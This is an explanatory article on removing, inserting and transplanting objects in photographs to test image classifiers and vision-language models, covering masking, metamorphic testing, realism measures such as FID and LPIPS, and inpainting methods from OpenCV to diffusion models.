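# Removing and inserting objects in photographs to test or fool image classifiers

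## What an object-level edit is and what it is used for

An object-level edit removes, inserts or replaces one whole object in a photograph and is meant to leave everything else unchanged. Researchers use such edits to find out what an image model relies on when it names the things in a picture. They might delete the mouse from a photograph of a desk, run the model on both versions and compare the outputs. People can also use these edits to fool a model. The early studies, from 2018 and 2019, used models that are now well out of date, but papers from 2026 apply the method to systems that describe scenes, answer questions about pictures and drive cars.

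### What an image model puts out

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns a number for each possible label. In single-label classification, these numbers are probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the model's answer. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The subset used for a yearly competition has 1,000 categories and one official label per picture.

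Each picture has only one official label because, as *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains, labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and an algorithm would have no basis for choosing which of the two to name, so the organisers allowed five guesses. Top-5 error is the share of test pictures whose official label is missing from the model's five highest-ranked labels, and top-1 error is the share whose official label is not the model's highest-ranked label.

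In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators recheck the test pictures for 625 of the 1,000 categories. About 38% of the pictures had more than one correct label, and another 4% had none. So if a classifier's top answer changes from "keyboard" to "mouse" after a small edit, it may have moved from one correct answer to another.

Other kinds of model give the tester more output to check. A multi-label classifier scores each label separately, so "keyboard" and "mouse" can both score high. An object detector lists the objects it finds, each with a rectangle around it, a label and a confidence value. A semantic segmentation model assigns a label to every pixel. A vision-language model gives a written answer to a written question about a picture. The table shows what each should do when an edit removes the mouse from a desk that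 also holds a keyboard.

| Task | Output for the desk photograph | What should happen once the mouse is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Single-label classification | One probability per label, adding up to one | Depends on which object the official label named |
| Multi-label classification | A separate score for each label | "Mouse" falls, "keyboard" stays high |
| Object detection | A rectangle, label and confidence for each object | The mouse's rectangle disappears, the keyboard's stays |
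| Semantic segmentation | A label for every pixel | The mouse's pixels become "desk", the rest keep their labels |
| Vision-language question answering | An answer in words | "Is there a mouse?" goes from yes to no; "Is there a keyboard?" stays yes |

A vision-language model can also be used as a classifier, but its answers then have to be matched to a fixed set of labels, and the choice of method has a large effect. When Kisel and colleagues gave LLaVA-OneVision the full list of 1,000 class names and counted only exact matches, it was right on 43% of the pictures. When they let it name the object freely and had a program pick the class name closest in meaning, it was right on 62% of the same pictures. Anyone who compares answers before and after an edit therefore has to keep the question and the matching method fixed, or the results will include differences unrelated to the object.

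### Removal, insertion and transplant in one formula

To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers. A mask, written m, is a second grid of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel to be edited and a 0 everywhere else. Every edit in this family then has the form

edited image = (1 − m) × original + m × new content

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, give this formula for attacks that replace part of a picture, but nothing in it depends on the motive.

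*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduces its method with an ImageNet photograph of a desk with a mouse and a keyboard. In a similar photograph, with brightness measured from 0 to 255, a keyboard pixel outside the mask might have brightness 40. There m is 0, so the formula returns 1 × 40 + 0 × (new content) = 40, and the pixel is unchanged. A pixel on the dark mouse, inside the mask, might have brightness 25. There m is 1, so if the new content is pale desk with brightness 180, the formula returns 0 × 25 + 1 × 180 = 180.

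That edit was a removal. The mask covers the mouse, and the new content is desk surface that an inpainting program generated to match the surrounding pixels.

For an insertion, the original photograph shows a desk with only the keyboard. The mask now marks the outline that the mouse will occupy, and the new content is a picture of a mouse. A transplant is an insertion whose object comes from another photograph. One cuts the mouse out along its own mask, shifts the cut-out and the mask to the chosen spot on the desk, and applies the formula. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) uses this method, copying the pixels inside the object's mask and leaving all others unchanged, for example to put an elephant into a living room. The paper also copies objects to a second place within the same photograph, since it is arguably unfair to expect a network to cope with two kinds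 of object that it never saw together in training. Adding a second copy of the desk's own mouse would be a transplant of this kind.

Replacement combines removal and insertion. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of editing tools, describes the typical sequence as finding the object, removing it by inpainting and inserting the new one in the same place. If a smaller stapler replaces the mouse, the mask still has to cover the mouse's whole outline, so the new content includes both the stapler and a rim of generated desk around it.

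The formula keeps the exact value of every pixel outside the mask, but some traces of the object may lie there too. For example, a mask that follows the outline of a mouse leaves the mouse's shadow on the desk. Some newer tools take a typed instruction such as "remove the mouse" and return a whole new picture, so other pixels may also change, and the rest of the picture has to be checked. Zang and colleagues report that people who build training data for these editors do such checks, including measuring the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and edited pictures.

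### Testing a model and fooling it

Testers use edited pictures to find out what a model relies on. The first difficulty is that an edited picture is new, so there is no official output to compare the model's output against. Tian and colleagues solve this with metamorphic testing, a software engineering technique that needs only a rule connecting two outputs. They give the example of a program that computes sines. A tester can check that sin(π + x) equals −sin(x) without knowing the sine of any particular number, and if the equation doesn't hold, the program has a fault.

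Two metamorphic relations, which state how a model's output should respond to a change in its input, have been proposed for images. The output should stay similar when an edit changes only regions outside the target object, and it should become dissimilar when an edit removes the target object. The same edit can serve either relation, depending on the target. In a photograph of a computer mouse and a keyboard, deleting the mouse removes the target object for a model that identifies mice but preserves it for a model that identifies keyboards.

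An attack looks for an edit that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. It is white-box if the attacker knows the model's inner workings and black-box if the attacker sees only its outputs. Tian and colleagues turn their two relations into two attack scenarios. In the first, the edited picture contains the object but gets another label, and in the second, it lacks the object but still gets the object's label.

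The two uses sometimes overlap. A copy/paste attack inserts one natural image into another to make the classifier give a wrong label. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) uses this attack to check an explanation. The researchers used a program to generate patterns that fool a network, looked for any that resembled a real object, and then pasted photographs of that object into other pictures to test their guess about the network.

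Test results and attack results should be read differently. A tester who wants to know how often a model relies on the wrong cue has to choose pictures and edits without looking at the outcome. An attacker can try a hundred positions for an inserted object and keep the one that works. A successful attack therefore proves that a failure exists, but gives little idea of how common it is in ordinary photographs.

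Object-level edits also differ from two better-known ways to fool a classifier, pixel perturbations and adversarial patches. A pixel perturbation changes the values of many pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern computed to change the prediction. An object-level edit visibly changes a limited region, by any amount. An adversarial patch is also visible, but an optimisation program has tuned its pattern to push the classifier towards a chosen label. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) put a sticker of this kind on a table beside a banana, and the classifier's prediction changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

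Brown and colleagues also tried a plain picture of a toaster in place of the optimised patch, and it fooled the classifiers far less often. Ordinary objects are therefore less effective for attacks, but they have an advantage in testing. Unlike optimised patches, mice and staplers are found on real desks, so a failure on the edited picture could also happen in normal use.

### The argument behind every test

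Suppose a multi-label classifier gives "keyboard" a high score on the desk photograph and a low one once the mouse is gone. It is tempting to conclude that the model was using the mouse to recognise the keyboard. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The edit changed only the object.
2. The result is a picture the model ought to handle.
3. The right answer after the edit is known.
4. The output changed, or failed to change, in a way that this answer does not justify.

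If all four conditions hold, the model depends on the object or its context in a way it should not. If the first fails, the model may have reacted to a smudge on the desk. If the second fails, the picture may be so odd that we learn little about normal photographs from a wrong answer.

Researchers rely on these premises in their design choices, though they seldom list them. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, cites the first two to explain why it fills the gap with photorealistic inpainting instead of flat colour or blur. Inpainting confines the intended change to the mask, keeps the picture closer to the model's training data, and lets researchers attribute a change in output to the missing object. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) relies on the first premise when it discards pairs of pictures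 in which a car has been removed but the red glare of its tail-lights remains.

The third premise is easiest to satisfy with yes-or-no questions. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024), in *BEAF*, remove an apple from a picture and ask a vision-language model whether there is an apple. The answer should change from yes to no, and answers about the other objects should stay the same. A free description of a scene has no single right version, so Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, had 227 people describe original and edited pictures and used the change in their descriptions as the standard for the models. This is a weaker standard than a known right answer, because a model that departs from the human pattern has not necessarily made a mistake.

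A large change in a model's output after an object is removed can be correct. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) includes a picture of a woman in sunglasses beside a road sign, paired with a statement that describes her that way. Removing the sunglasses shifted the probabilities that the model gave to its possible answers by 0.996 on a scale from 0 to 1. They should shift, because the statement is no longer true. A model can also fail by not changing its output when it should. *HII-DPO* (2026) found that vision-language models of various sizes kept reporting objects that were no longer in the picture, and attributed this to the rest of the scene, which had usually appeared with the object in training.

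Researchers disagree about when a classifier should not use an object's surroundings. Tian and colleagues treat any prediction that draws on the surroundings instead of the object as inappropriate. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, want models to use context when it is available, and consider it a problem only when the context outweighs the object itself. Under their rule for a classifier, removing some other object from a picture that contains a keyboard must not lower the "keyboard" score below what the picture gets when only the keyboard is removed.

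Suppose a model's "keyboard" score is 0.9 on the original photo of a desk, 0.7 with the mouse removed and 0.1 with the keyboard removed. The model passes Shetty and colleagues' rule because 0.7 is well above 0.1. The drop from 0.9 to 0.7 may still violate Tian and colleagues' first relation, depending on how large a difference the tester tolerates.

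## What makes an edited photograph realistic

A test with edited photographs needs pictures that the model ought to handle, and researchers usually defend theirs by calling them realistic. That word covers three separate properties. Visual realism is how well an edited picture could pass for an unedited photograph. Scene plausibility is how likely the arrangement of objects is in the world, whether or not the edit is visible. Closeness to the training pictures is how much the edited picture resembles the photographs the model learned from, in both content and fine pixel detail.

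### Three hard cases

An edited photograph can have perfect edges, light and shadow and still be unrealistic if it puts an object where that object is rarely found, such as an elephant in a living room. The ordinary photographs used to train a model include many elephants and many living rooms, but hardly any show both together.

An edited photograph can show an ordinary scene and still look fake, as when a cup pasted onto a table has a jagged rim. Other edits leave traces that people don't notice. If an editor removes a mug and fills the gap with a generated patch of desk, the patch may lack the faint noise that the camera left in the rest of the photograph. The desk looks normal to viewers, but a network receives the raw pixel values, some of which are unusual.

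| Edit | Visual realism | Scene plausibility | Closeness to training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless elephant in a living room | High | Low | Familiar parts, rare combination |
| Badly cut cup on a table | Low | High | Familiar scene, unusual edges |
| Invisible removal with odd pixel statistics | High | High | Familiar scene, unusual fine detail |

Networks can learn to detect traces of editing when their training rewards it. In *Learning a Discriminative Model for the Perception of Realism in Composite Images*, Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2015) trained a network to tell photographs from composites, which are pictures assembled from parts of other pictures. When they made the training composites by cutting and pasting at random, the network mainly learned to spot the sharp edges that pasting leaves. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to detect edits, so a given trace may or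 may not change its answer. Testers check this with control edits, which are of the same kind and size but leave the object of interest alone.

The kind of realism that matters most depends on the purpose of the edit. A tester who wants to show that removing an object changed a prediction mainly needs the edited photograph to be similar to the classifier's training images, and looking realistic to people is only a rough proxy for that similarity. Someone estimating how often a classifier will fail in everyday use also needs the scene to be plausible. An attacker needs the photograph to look realistic if a person will see it.

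### The cues that reveal an edit

Edits often go wrong first at the object's boundary. A mask that is slightly too large includes a rim of the object's old background, and one that is too small cuts off hair or fingers. Even a perfect outline looks cut out if the picture changes from object to background within one pixel, because lenses blur that transition a little. Zhu and colleagues soften the transition by feathering the mask, so that its values fall gradually from 1 to 0 near the edge. If a dark mouse has brightness 25 and the desk 180, an edge pixel with a mask value of 0.5 has brightness 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 180 = 102.5.

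Mismatched colour gives away many composites with clean edges. An object photographed under a warm lamp keeps its orange tint when an editor moves it into a bluish outdoor scene. *Using Color Compatibility for Assessing Image Realism* (Lalonde and Efros, 2007) considered two explanations for why such an object looks wrong. People may prefer colour combinations that are common in nature, or they may only want the colours within one picture to agree.

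People are much worse at judging the direction of light. Tan, Lalonde and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes*, using pictures from 15 webcams. They cut a building out of one picture and pasted it into another that the same webcam had taken at a different time of day, so the geometry matched and only the light was wrong. Five viewers, who knew which building might have changed, had up to ten seconds to judge whether each picture was real or fake.

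Overall accuracy was 68%, which Tan and colleagues compare with a chance level of 50%. That baseline is too low, because 12 of the 16 lighting combinations for each scene were mismatched, so a viewer who called everything fake would have scored 75%. Viewers called about 67% of the mismatched pictures fake and about 28% of the pictures with consistent light, so they noticed the mismatches to some extent but not reliably. Results also varied widely by scene. With the same pair of lighting conditions, all five viewers caught the mismatch in one scene and none did in another.

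A second experiment used computer-rendered views of Dublin, which let the researchers control the sun's position. Fourteen people saw three pictures at a time and picked the least realistic. They sometimes noticed the smallest error in the sun's position and sometimes missed the largest, so Tan and colleagues don't give an angle below which errors go unnoticed. Flat-fronted buildings made errors easier to see when the sun struck the main face.

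Shadows and reflections lie outside an object's outline, so simple pasting gets them wrong. A pasted cup seems to hover if there is no dark line where it meets the table. Removing a cup can leave its reflection in a window, much as removing cars in the driving study left the glare of their tail-lights.

How large an object seems depends on its depth in the scene as well as its size in the picture. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, point out that a chair drawn at one fixed size can look smaller than a cup if it stands in the foreground, and larger than a refrigerator if it stands at the back. An editor therefore can't choose the right size for an object without considering where it will stand. Mismatched perspective causes a related error. A car photographed from a bridge shows its roof, so it seems to tip towards the viewer when it is pasted into a picture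 taken at street level.

Most objects also need something to rest on. A floating fire hydrant looks wrong but a floating balloon doesn't, so judging whether an object needs support depends partly on knowing what it is.

Plain pasting can get occlusion order (which object hides which) wrong, because the copied pixels overwrite whatever was there and the new object always ends up in front. A cat that should sit behind a fence covers the fence. The opposite fault arises when the object was partly hidden in its source photograph. A dog that stood behind a chair, for example, is pasted with a gap in the shape of the chair leg. *OPA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a collection of composites for judging object placement, avoided this gap by using only objects that nothing else covered.

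Sharpness and noise are the hardest cues for people to judge, though perhaps the easiest for programs to detect. A sharp object looks pasted in when everything else at its distance is blurred. Enlarging a small cut-out softens it and smears its noise, and a region from another file may have a different history of JPEG compression. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (Yang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) lists forensic detectors that use these traces, including one that exploits compression artefacts and another that combines the visible colours with a noise-sensitive fingerprint of the picture.

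### What unexpected scenes do to people

A model's failure to recognise a hydrant in a kitchen is weaker evidence of a fault if people also struggle to recognise it. Psychologists have measured people's difficulty with such out-of-place objects for decades.

Biederman and colleagues made 247 slides by laying transparent sheets with drawn objects over 17 background drawings. The object stood where it belonged in some slides and broke one to three of five relations in the rest: support, interposition (an object should block the view of what is behind it), probability, position and familiar size. A hydrant in a kitchen breaks probability. A hydrant on top of a mailbox in a street breaks position but not probability, since hydrants do occur in streets.

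Ninety-six students each read the name of an object, saw a slide for 150 milliseconds (too short for a second glance), and then saw a dot marking one location. They had to decide whether the named object had been there. They missed 24.9% of the objects in normal positions and 45.0% of those that broke at least one relation.

A higher miss rate could simply mean that people say "no" more readily when a scene looks odd. Biederman and colleagues therefore also computed d′, which separates the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart from the readiness to say "yes":

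d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means pure guessing. d′ was 1.62 when no relation was broken, and fell to 1.14 with one broken relation, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three, so the students did see the misplaced objects less well. The exception was interposition, which didn't lower d′ when broken, even though background lines ran straight through the object.

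Students detected a normally placed hydrant equally well whether or not a giant sofa floated elsewhere in the street. They were worse at detecting misplaced objects, but not the objects around them. A model that misses an elephant inserted into a living room therefore shares a human weakness to some degree, but a model that stops detecting the sofa because of the elephant shows a weakness the students did not.

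These were line drawings. In 2004 Davenport and Potter studied the question with edited colour photographs that each contained one prominent object, as Davenport (2007) recounts. Davenport's own experiments found that people report related objects more accurately than unrelated ones, whatever the background. Her thesis, *Context in object and scene perception*, also found that people perceive the background more accurately when the objects in it are plausible, so an odd object can make the setting harder to name.

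Context doesn't always have this effect. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports two online experiments with 300 participants, in which people did worse on objects that fitted the scene. One task timed how quickly they noticed a change, and the other measured how accurately they told objects apart, in a design meant to rule out bias. The findings probably differ because the tasks do. A fitting scene may help people name an object but lead them to pay less attention to its details.

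When testing a model on edited pictures, it makes sense to show people the same pictures and ask them the same question. The comparison has to account for viewing time. Biederman's students had 150 milliseconds to look, so their error rates don't justify a model's errors if its users would have several seconds.

### Asking people how real a picture looks

Human judgement is the most direct measure of visual realism. Lalonde and Efros built a widely used test set of 719 pictures. Zhu and colleagues describe it as containing 180 natural photographs, 180 realistic composites and 359 unrealistic ones, as labelled by three observers. They then collected about 13 new ratings per picture from online workers, on a four-step scale from "definitely unrealistic" to "definitely realistic".

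The workers' score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen realistic picture has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unrealistic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The workers reached 0.91, so even the average rating from a dozen people did not fully match the labels of the original three.

One person may rate a picture "probably realistic" while another with the same impression rates it "definitely realistic". Forced-choice studies avoid this problem by making people choose between pictures. Zhu and colleagues showed workers pairs of pictures made from the same source by two different methods and asked which looked more real. They compared four methods, which gave six pairs for each of 719 source pictures, and collected ten judgements per pair, for a total of 43,140 choices. They then used a statistical model to turn the choices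 into a realism score for each method.

Zhu and colleagues compared plain cut-and-paste with three ways of recolouring the object to match its surroundings. On unrealistic composites, their own recolouring method raised the score from −0.024 for plain pasting to 0.311. On composites that already looked real, it made almost no difference (0.279 against 0.263 for plain pasting). The two older recolouring methods lowered the score on these composites, to −0.299 and −0.242, because they adjusted the object's colours whether or not anything was wrong. A tester who runs every edit through a colour-matching program can therefore make realistic edits look worse.

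### Scores from trained networks

Asking people to judge realism is slow, so researchers train networks to predict their judgments. Zhu and colleagues took about 11,000 photographs and replaced objects in them with others of the same category and a similar outline, such as one car with another. They then trained a network to distinguish the originals from the composites, without using any human ratings of realism.

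On the 719 pictures, the network scored 0.84 on the same measure. Further training with some of the human labels raised its score to 0.88, close to the workers' 0.91. The earlier method of Lalonde and Efros scored 0.81, but it needed to know where the inserted object was.

The network's skill is narrow because every swap in its training composites kept the category and the layout, so it never had to learn where objects belong. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture semantics, layout or perspective. It could give an excellent score to an image of an elephant in a living room if the elephant were blended in flawlessly.

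The learned realism score also failed on pictures unlike those in its training data. When a program recoloured objects solely to raise the score, it sometimes produced extreme colours that looked false to people. Zhu and colleagues suspected that such colours had never occurred in the training images, real or composite. They added the bad results to the training set as negative examples and retrained, three times, and the human scores rose from −0.162 to 0.045 and then 0.117. Anyone who optimises edits against a learned score should expect the same problem and have people check the results.

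Placement scores measure how plausible an object's placement is in a scene. For the OPA dataset, Liu and colleagues took 47 kinds of object, chose 100 suitable backgrounds for each kind, and pasted the objects in at random sizes and locations. They used a classifier to remove the plainly absurd composites. Four annotators with two weeks of training then marked each remaining composite as reasonable or unreasonable. They were instructed to judge only size, support, occlusion, perspective and whether the location made sense, and to ignore lighting, colour, shadows and rough edges.

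The collection keeps only the pictures on which all four agreed, 24,964 reasonable and 48,506 unreasonable. It contains no untouched photographs. If Liu and colleagues had used real photographs as the good examples, a network could have succeeded by detecting jagged edges without learning anything about placement.

Their scoring network, SimOPA, receives the composite and the mask of the inserted object. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on reasonable and on unreasonable pictures, was 84.2%. The same kind of network reached 77.2% without the mask, so knowing which object to judge helps a great deal. Both figures are for clear cases only, because the dataset excludes every picture on which the annotators disagreed. The backgrounds also suited each kind of object from the start, so a good result on OPA is weak evidence of how well a network would judge unusual placements, such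 as an elephant indoors. The dataset is still used, for example in *Hybrid Generative-Discriminative Object Placement* (2026), which trains and tests on it.

Vision-language models can now do such labelling, with mixed success. Yang and colleagues asked three large models whether each object in their edited pictures had a reasonable location and size and fitted with the objects around it, and told them to disregard image quality. When all three models gave the same answer, people agreed with it 95% of the time in a sample of 1,000 pictures.

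A small model did far worse. It was tested on 2,000 unedited photographs, where every object's location was counted as reasonable, and accepted the location in only 47.6% of cases. Training on the large models' answers raised this to 91.4%. A tester who uses a language model to screen edits for plausibility should first try it on unedited photographs and count how many it wrongly rejects.

### What FID and LPIPS compute

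Papers on image editing often report two automatic numbers as evidence of realism. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a set of edited pictures with a set of real photographs. A network called Inception turns each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its content. For each set one then computes the average list, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how the numbers vary together:

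FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum along a matrix's diagonal. If each picture had only one number, the formula would reduce to the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the photographs had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the edited pictures had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, FID would be (5 − 6)² + (2 − 1)² = 2, where lower is better.

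FID comes closest to measuring how similar edited photographs are to the training pictures, provided the comparison photographs resemble the model's training data. But it scores whole sets of photographs, and Liu and colleagues object that it can't evaluate an individual composite. The same objection appears in the survey *Making Images Real Again* (2021). A tester therefore can't use FID to find and discard the ten worst edits. Object-level edits also leave most of each picture unchanged, so a few floating cups may barely change the averages.

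Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, or LPIPS, compares two individual pictures and gives identical ones a score of 0. It passes both through a neural network and, at several layers, takes the difference between their internal values at each position. It then squares and weights these differences, averages them over the positions and adds up the results from each layer. The weights were fitted to human judgements about which of two distorted patches looked more like an original.

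*Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) uses both LPIPS and FID for attacks on classifiers of faces and animals. The program searches for a picture that changes the classifier's output as much as possible, using LPIPS to keep it similar to the original. LPIPS suits this search because the picture is meant to change little. The paper reports FID, at best 36.61, as a sign of quality.

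LPIPS can be misleading for object removal because it measures similarity to the original photograph, and a successful edit has to differ from the original inside the mask. An editor that returns the photograph unchanged gets a perfect score of 0, while one that removes the object cleanly gets a worse score. LPIPS is more useful outside the mask, where nothing should have changed.

Some researchers measure realism indirectly, by testing whether a detector improves after training on the edited pictures. Liu and colleagues also distrust this test, because earlier work had found that even composites made at random could improve a detector.

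### What current editors change

The human studies above tested cut-and-paste and recolouring. Current editing tools generate the new pixels with diffusion models, which build a picture from noise step by step and fit it to its surroundings. This avoids many of the boundary and colour faults of the older methods, but the resulting scene can still be implausible.

Yang and colleagues took photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and used the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to replace one randomly chosen object in each with something from a random one of 80 categories. They used an object detector to check that the new object had appeared, and retried failed replacements up to twice. Random replacement is an easy way to make a large test set, but of the 73,929 pictures on which the three labelling models agreed, about 88% contained an object that didn't belong, such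 as an elephant in a living room.

Stronger editing models don't solve this problem, and they are worse for some tests. Yang and colleagues found that Flux and Qwen Image produced more faithful pictures than the older model when the object suited the scene. They also found that the two models were less able to produce objects that didn't suit the scene and gave less exact control over where the edit went. A tester who needs an implausible insertion may get a better one from the older model.

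How often people notice edits made by current tools remains uncertain. The annotators who checked Yang and colleagues' pictures judged whether the new object was there and whether it fitted, which is different from spotting an edit. Tan and colleagues' figure of 67% doesn't settle the question either, because it comes from pasted buildings and viewers who knew where to look. A claim that people can't see a set of edits therefore needs its own forced-choice trial, using pictures from the same editing tool. The trial also needs untouched photographs, because people will call some of those fake too.

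## How an object is removed from a photograph

To remove a mug from a photograph of a desk, an editor has to find the mug's pixels, mask them, fill the gap with desk, and remove the mug's shadow and reflection outside the mask. A mistake at any step can leave traces of the mug or put a new object in its place. Either would spoil a test of how a model behaves without the mug.

### Finding the object and drawing the mask

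Large test sets need programs to draw the masks. *OSOR* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) combines two widely used programs. GroundingDINO draws a rectangle around the object that matches a written phrase, such as "the mug", and SAM 2 turns the rectangle into an outline.

The mask's outline is often slightly wrong. Oh and Kim (2024), in *Task-Decoupled Image Inpainting Framework for Class-specific Object Remover*, compared several removal systems on photographs of people and found that every system left faint outlines of the people. They suspect that the masks had missed a few of each person's pixels, which the systems then used to fill the gap. The usual remedy is dilation, which expands the mask to include every pixel within a chosen distance of it. This covers the missed pixels but also replaces more of the real background.

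Dilation rarely reaches the end of a long shadow. Researchers therefore distinguish an object mask, which covers only the mug, from an object-effect mask, which also covers its shadow and reflection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues make object-effect masks by photographing a scene with and without the object and marking every pixel that differs by more than a threshold (*Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention*, 2025). A tester who has only one photograph can't do this, so most removal systems start from an object mask.

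### Filling the gap without a trained network

The simplest way to remove an object is to fill its area with a flat colour. This deletes all of the object's detail but leaves a uniform patch with a hard edge, which is rare in ordinary photographs. Blurring the object avoids the hard edge but keeps its coarse colour and shape, so a blurred banana may still look like a yellow curve.

The free software library OpenCV offers two methods that spread the surrounding pixels into the gap. The Telea method works inward from the border. It gives each missing pixel a weighted average of the known pixels nearby, adjusted for how quickly the brightness changes there, and then treats the new pixel as known. The Navier–Stokes method uses equations from fluid flow to continue lines of equal brightness, such as a table edge behind a pencil, across the gap. Both work well on scratches and thin wires, but they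 fill a gap as wide as a mug with a smooth smear that has no wood grain.

Patch copying restores texture by finding a small square elsewhere in the picture that matches the known pixels at the gap's edge, pasting it in, and repeating until the gap is full. This works well for grass, gravel and brick. It can't produce anything that the picture doesn't already show, such as the one corner of a keyboard that the removed mug was hiding. If the picture contains a second mug, the program may also copy parts of that mug into the gap.

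### Networks trained to fill gaps

Researchers train an inpainting network by covering random parts of photographs and rewarding the network for restoring them. DeepFill, an influential early example, makes a rough fill and then refines it with features from similar-looking visible parts of the picture. Its second version added gated convolutions, which learn how much of the signal to pass on at each position, so that the empty pixels of an irregular gap have less influence.

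Wide gaps are difficult for such networks because an ordinary convolution computes each value from a small neighbourhood, often three pixels by three. In the middle of a wide gap, that neighbourhood contains only missing pixels, and information from the border needs many layers to get there. Suvorov, Logacheva and colleagues (2021), in *Resolution-robust Large Mask Inpainting with Fourier Convolutions*, address this with a network called LaMa. Its Fourier convolutions work as follows:

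1. Split the network's channels, which are grids of internal values, into a local and a global group. Ordinary convolutions process the local group.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each global channel, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves of different frequencies.
3. Adjust the strengths of these waves with a small trained layer.
4. Transform the result back into a grid and combine it with the local group.

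A row of four pixels with brightness 10, 20, 10 and 20 shows why this helps. Written as waves, the row is an average of 15 plus an alternation of 5 below and above it. Changing the strength of the alternation changes all four pixels, so a single layer can carry a pattern across the whole picture. This makes LaMa good at filling in repeating structures such as windows and chain-link fences.

On wide gaps in a standard set of scene photographs, LaMa had an FID of 2.21 and DeepFill's second version had 5.20, where lower is better. LaMa is also a much larger network, with 27 million trained values against 4 million, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Fourier step. To test that effect, Suvorov and colleagues replaced the Fourier step in LaMa with ordinary convolutions. FID rose to 3.51 on wide gaps but fell slightly on narrow gaps, from 0.63 to 0.60.

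LaMa is still useful because it is fast. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses it in a method for explaining classifiers that needs about 1,000 edited versions of each picture. Diffusion models would give better-looking fills, but making that many would take too much computing time.

### Diffusion inpainting

Most current removal systems use diffusion models. These usually work on a compressed version of the picture, which one network (the encoder) produces and another (the decoder) turns back into pixels. If z is the compressed original and ε is random noise, the version Zhou and colleagues use has three steps:

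noisy picture: zₜ = αₜz + σₜε

clean estimate: ẑ = (zₜ − σₜu) / αₜ

blended result: m × ẑ + (1 − m) × z

Here αₜ and σₜ set the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture, m is the mask, and u is the network's output, which acts as an estimate of the noise.

Suppose one compressed value on the mug is 2.0, with αₜ = 0.8, σₜ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. If the network outputs 0.5, the exact noise that was added, the clean estimate is (1.9 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 2.0, which restores the mug. A network trained for removal has to output a different value, such as 1.5, which gives a clean estimate of (1.9 − 0.9) / 0.8 = 1.25 and might represent the desk. Outside the mask, the blend keeps the original values, as in the masking formula for ordinary pixels.

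Many systems take dozens of smaller steps instead of one. In a common design, the program overwrites the area outside the mask after each step with the original, noised to the level that the next step requires:

zₜ₋₁ = m × (network's less noisy estimate) + (1 − m) × (αₜ₋₁z + σₜ₋₁ε)

The fill therefore takes shape next to the real desk at every stage, which helps the two to join up.

### Why a new object appears in the gap

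A general inpainter often replaces the mug with another mug. Winter, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectDrop*, trace this to what the inpainter computes. If Xₒ stands for the pixels under the mask and Xₛ for the rest of the scene, the inpainter draws its fill from

P(Xₒ | Xₛ = xₛ)

which is the probability of each possible fill, given the visible scene xₛ. With a tight mask, xₛ includes the mug's shadow. In photographs, a mug-shaped shadow on a desk nearly always has a mug beside it, so a mug is the most probable fill.

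The leftover shadow is probably only part of the cause. Zhou and colleagues tested FLUX Fill, a strong general inpainter, on RORD-Val, a set of scenes photographed with and without an object. Its FID was 118 with masks that covered only the object and improved only to 112 when the masks also covered the shadow. A version of their own removal system scored about 28.

Oh and Kim blame the way the network is trained. Random masks sometimes hide half a car and sometimes a whole car, and in both cases the training program treats the original photograph as the right answer. This is reasonable when half the car is still visible, but when the whole car is hidden, the program penalises the network for painting the empty road that a person removing the car would want.

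Their remedy is to train a separate remover for each class of object. For cars, they first train a "restorer" on photographs in which masks hide 40–60% of each car. They then train the remover on photographs without cars, covering parts of them with car-shaped masks, so that the original photograph shows the correct fill. They also penalize the remover when its fill resembles the restorer's. The restorer painted car-like features into a car-shaped mask even when the original photograph contained no car, which suggests that a mask's outline can itself prompt a network to paint an object.

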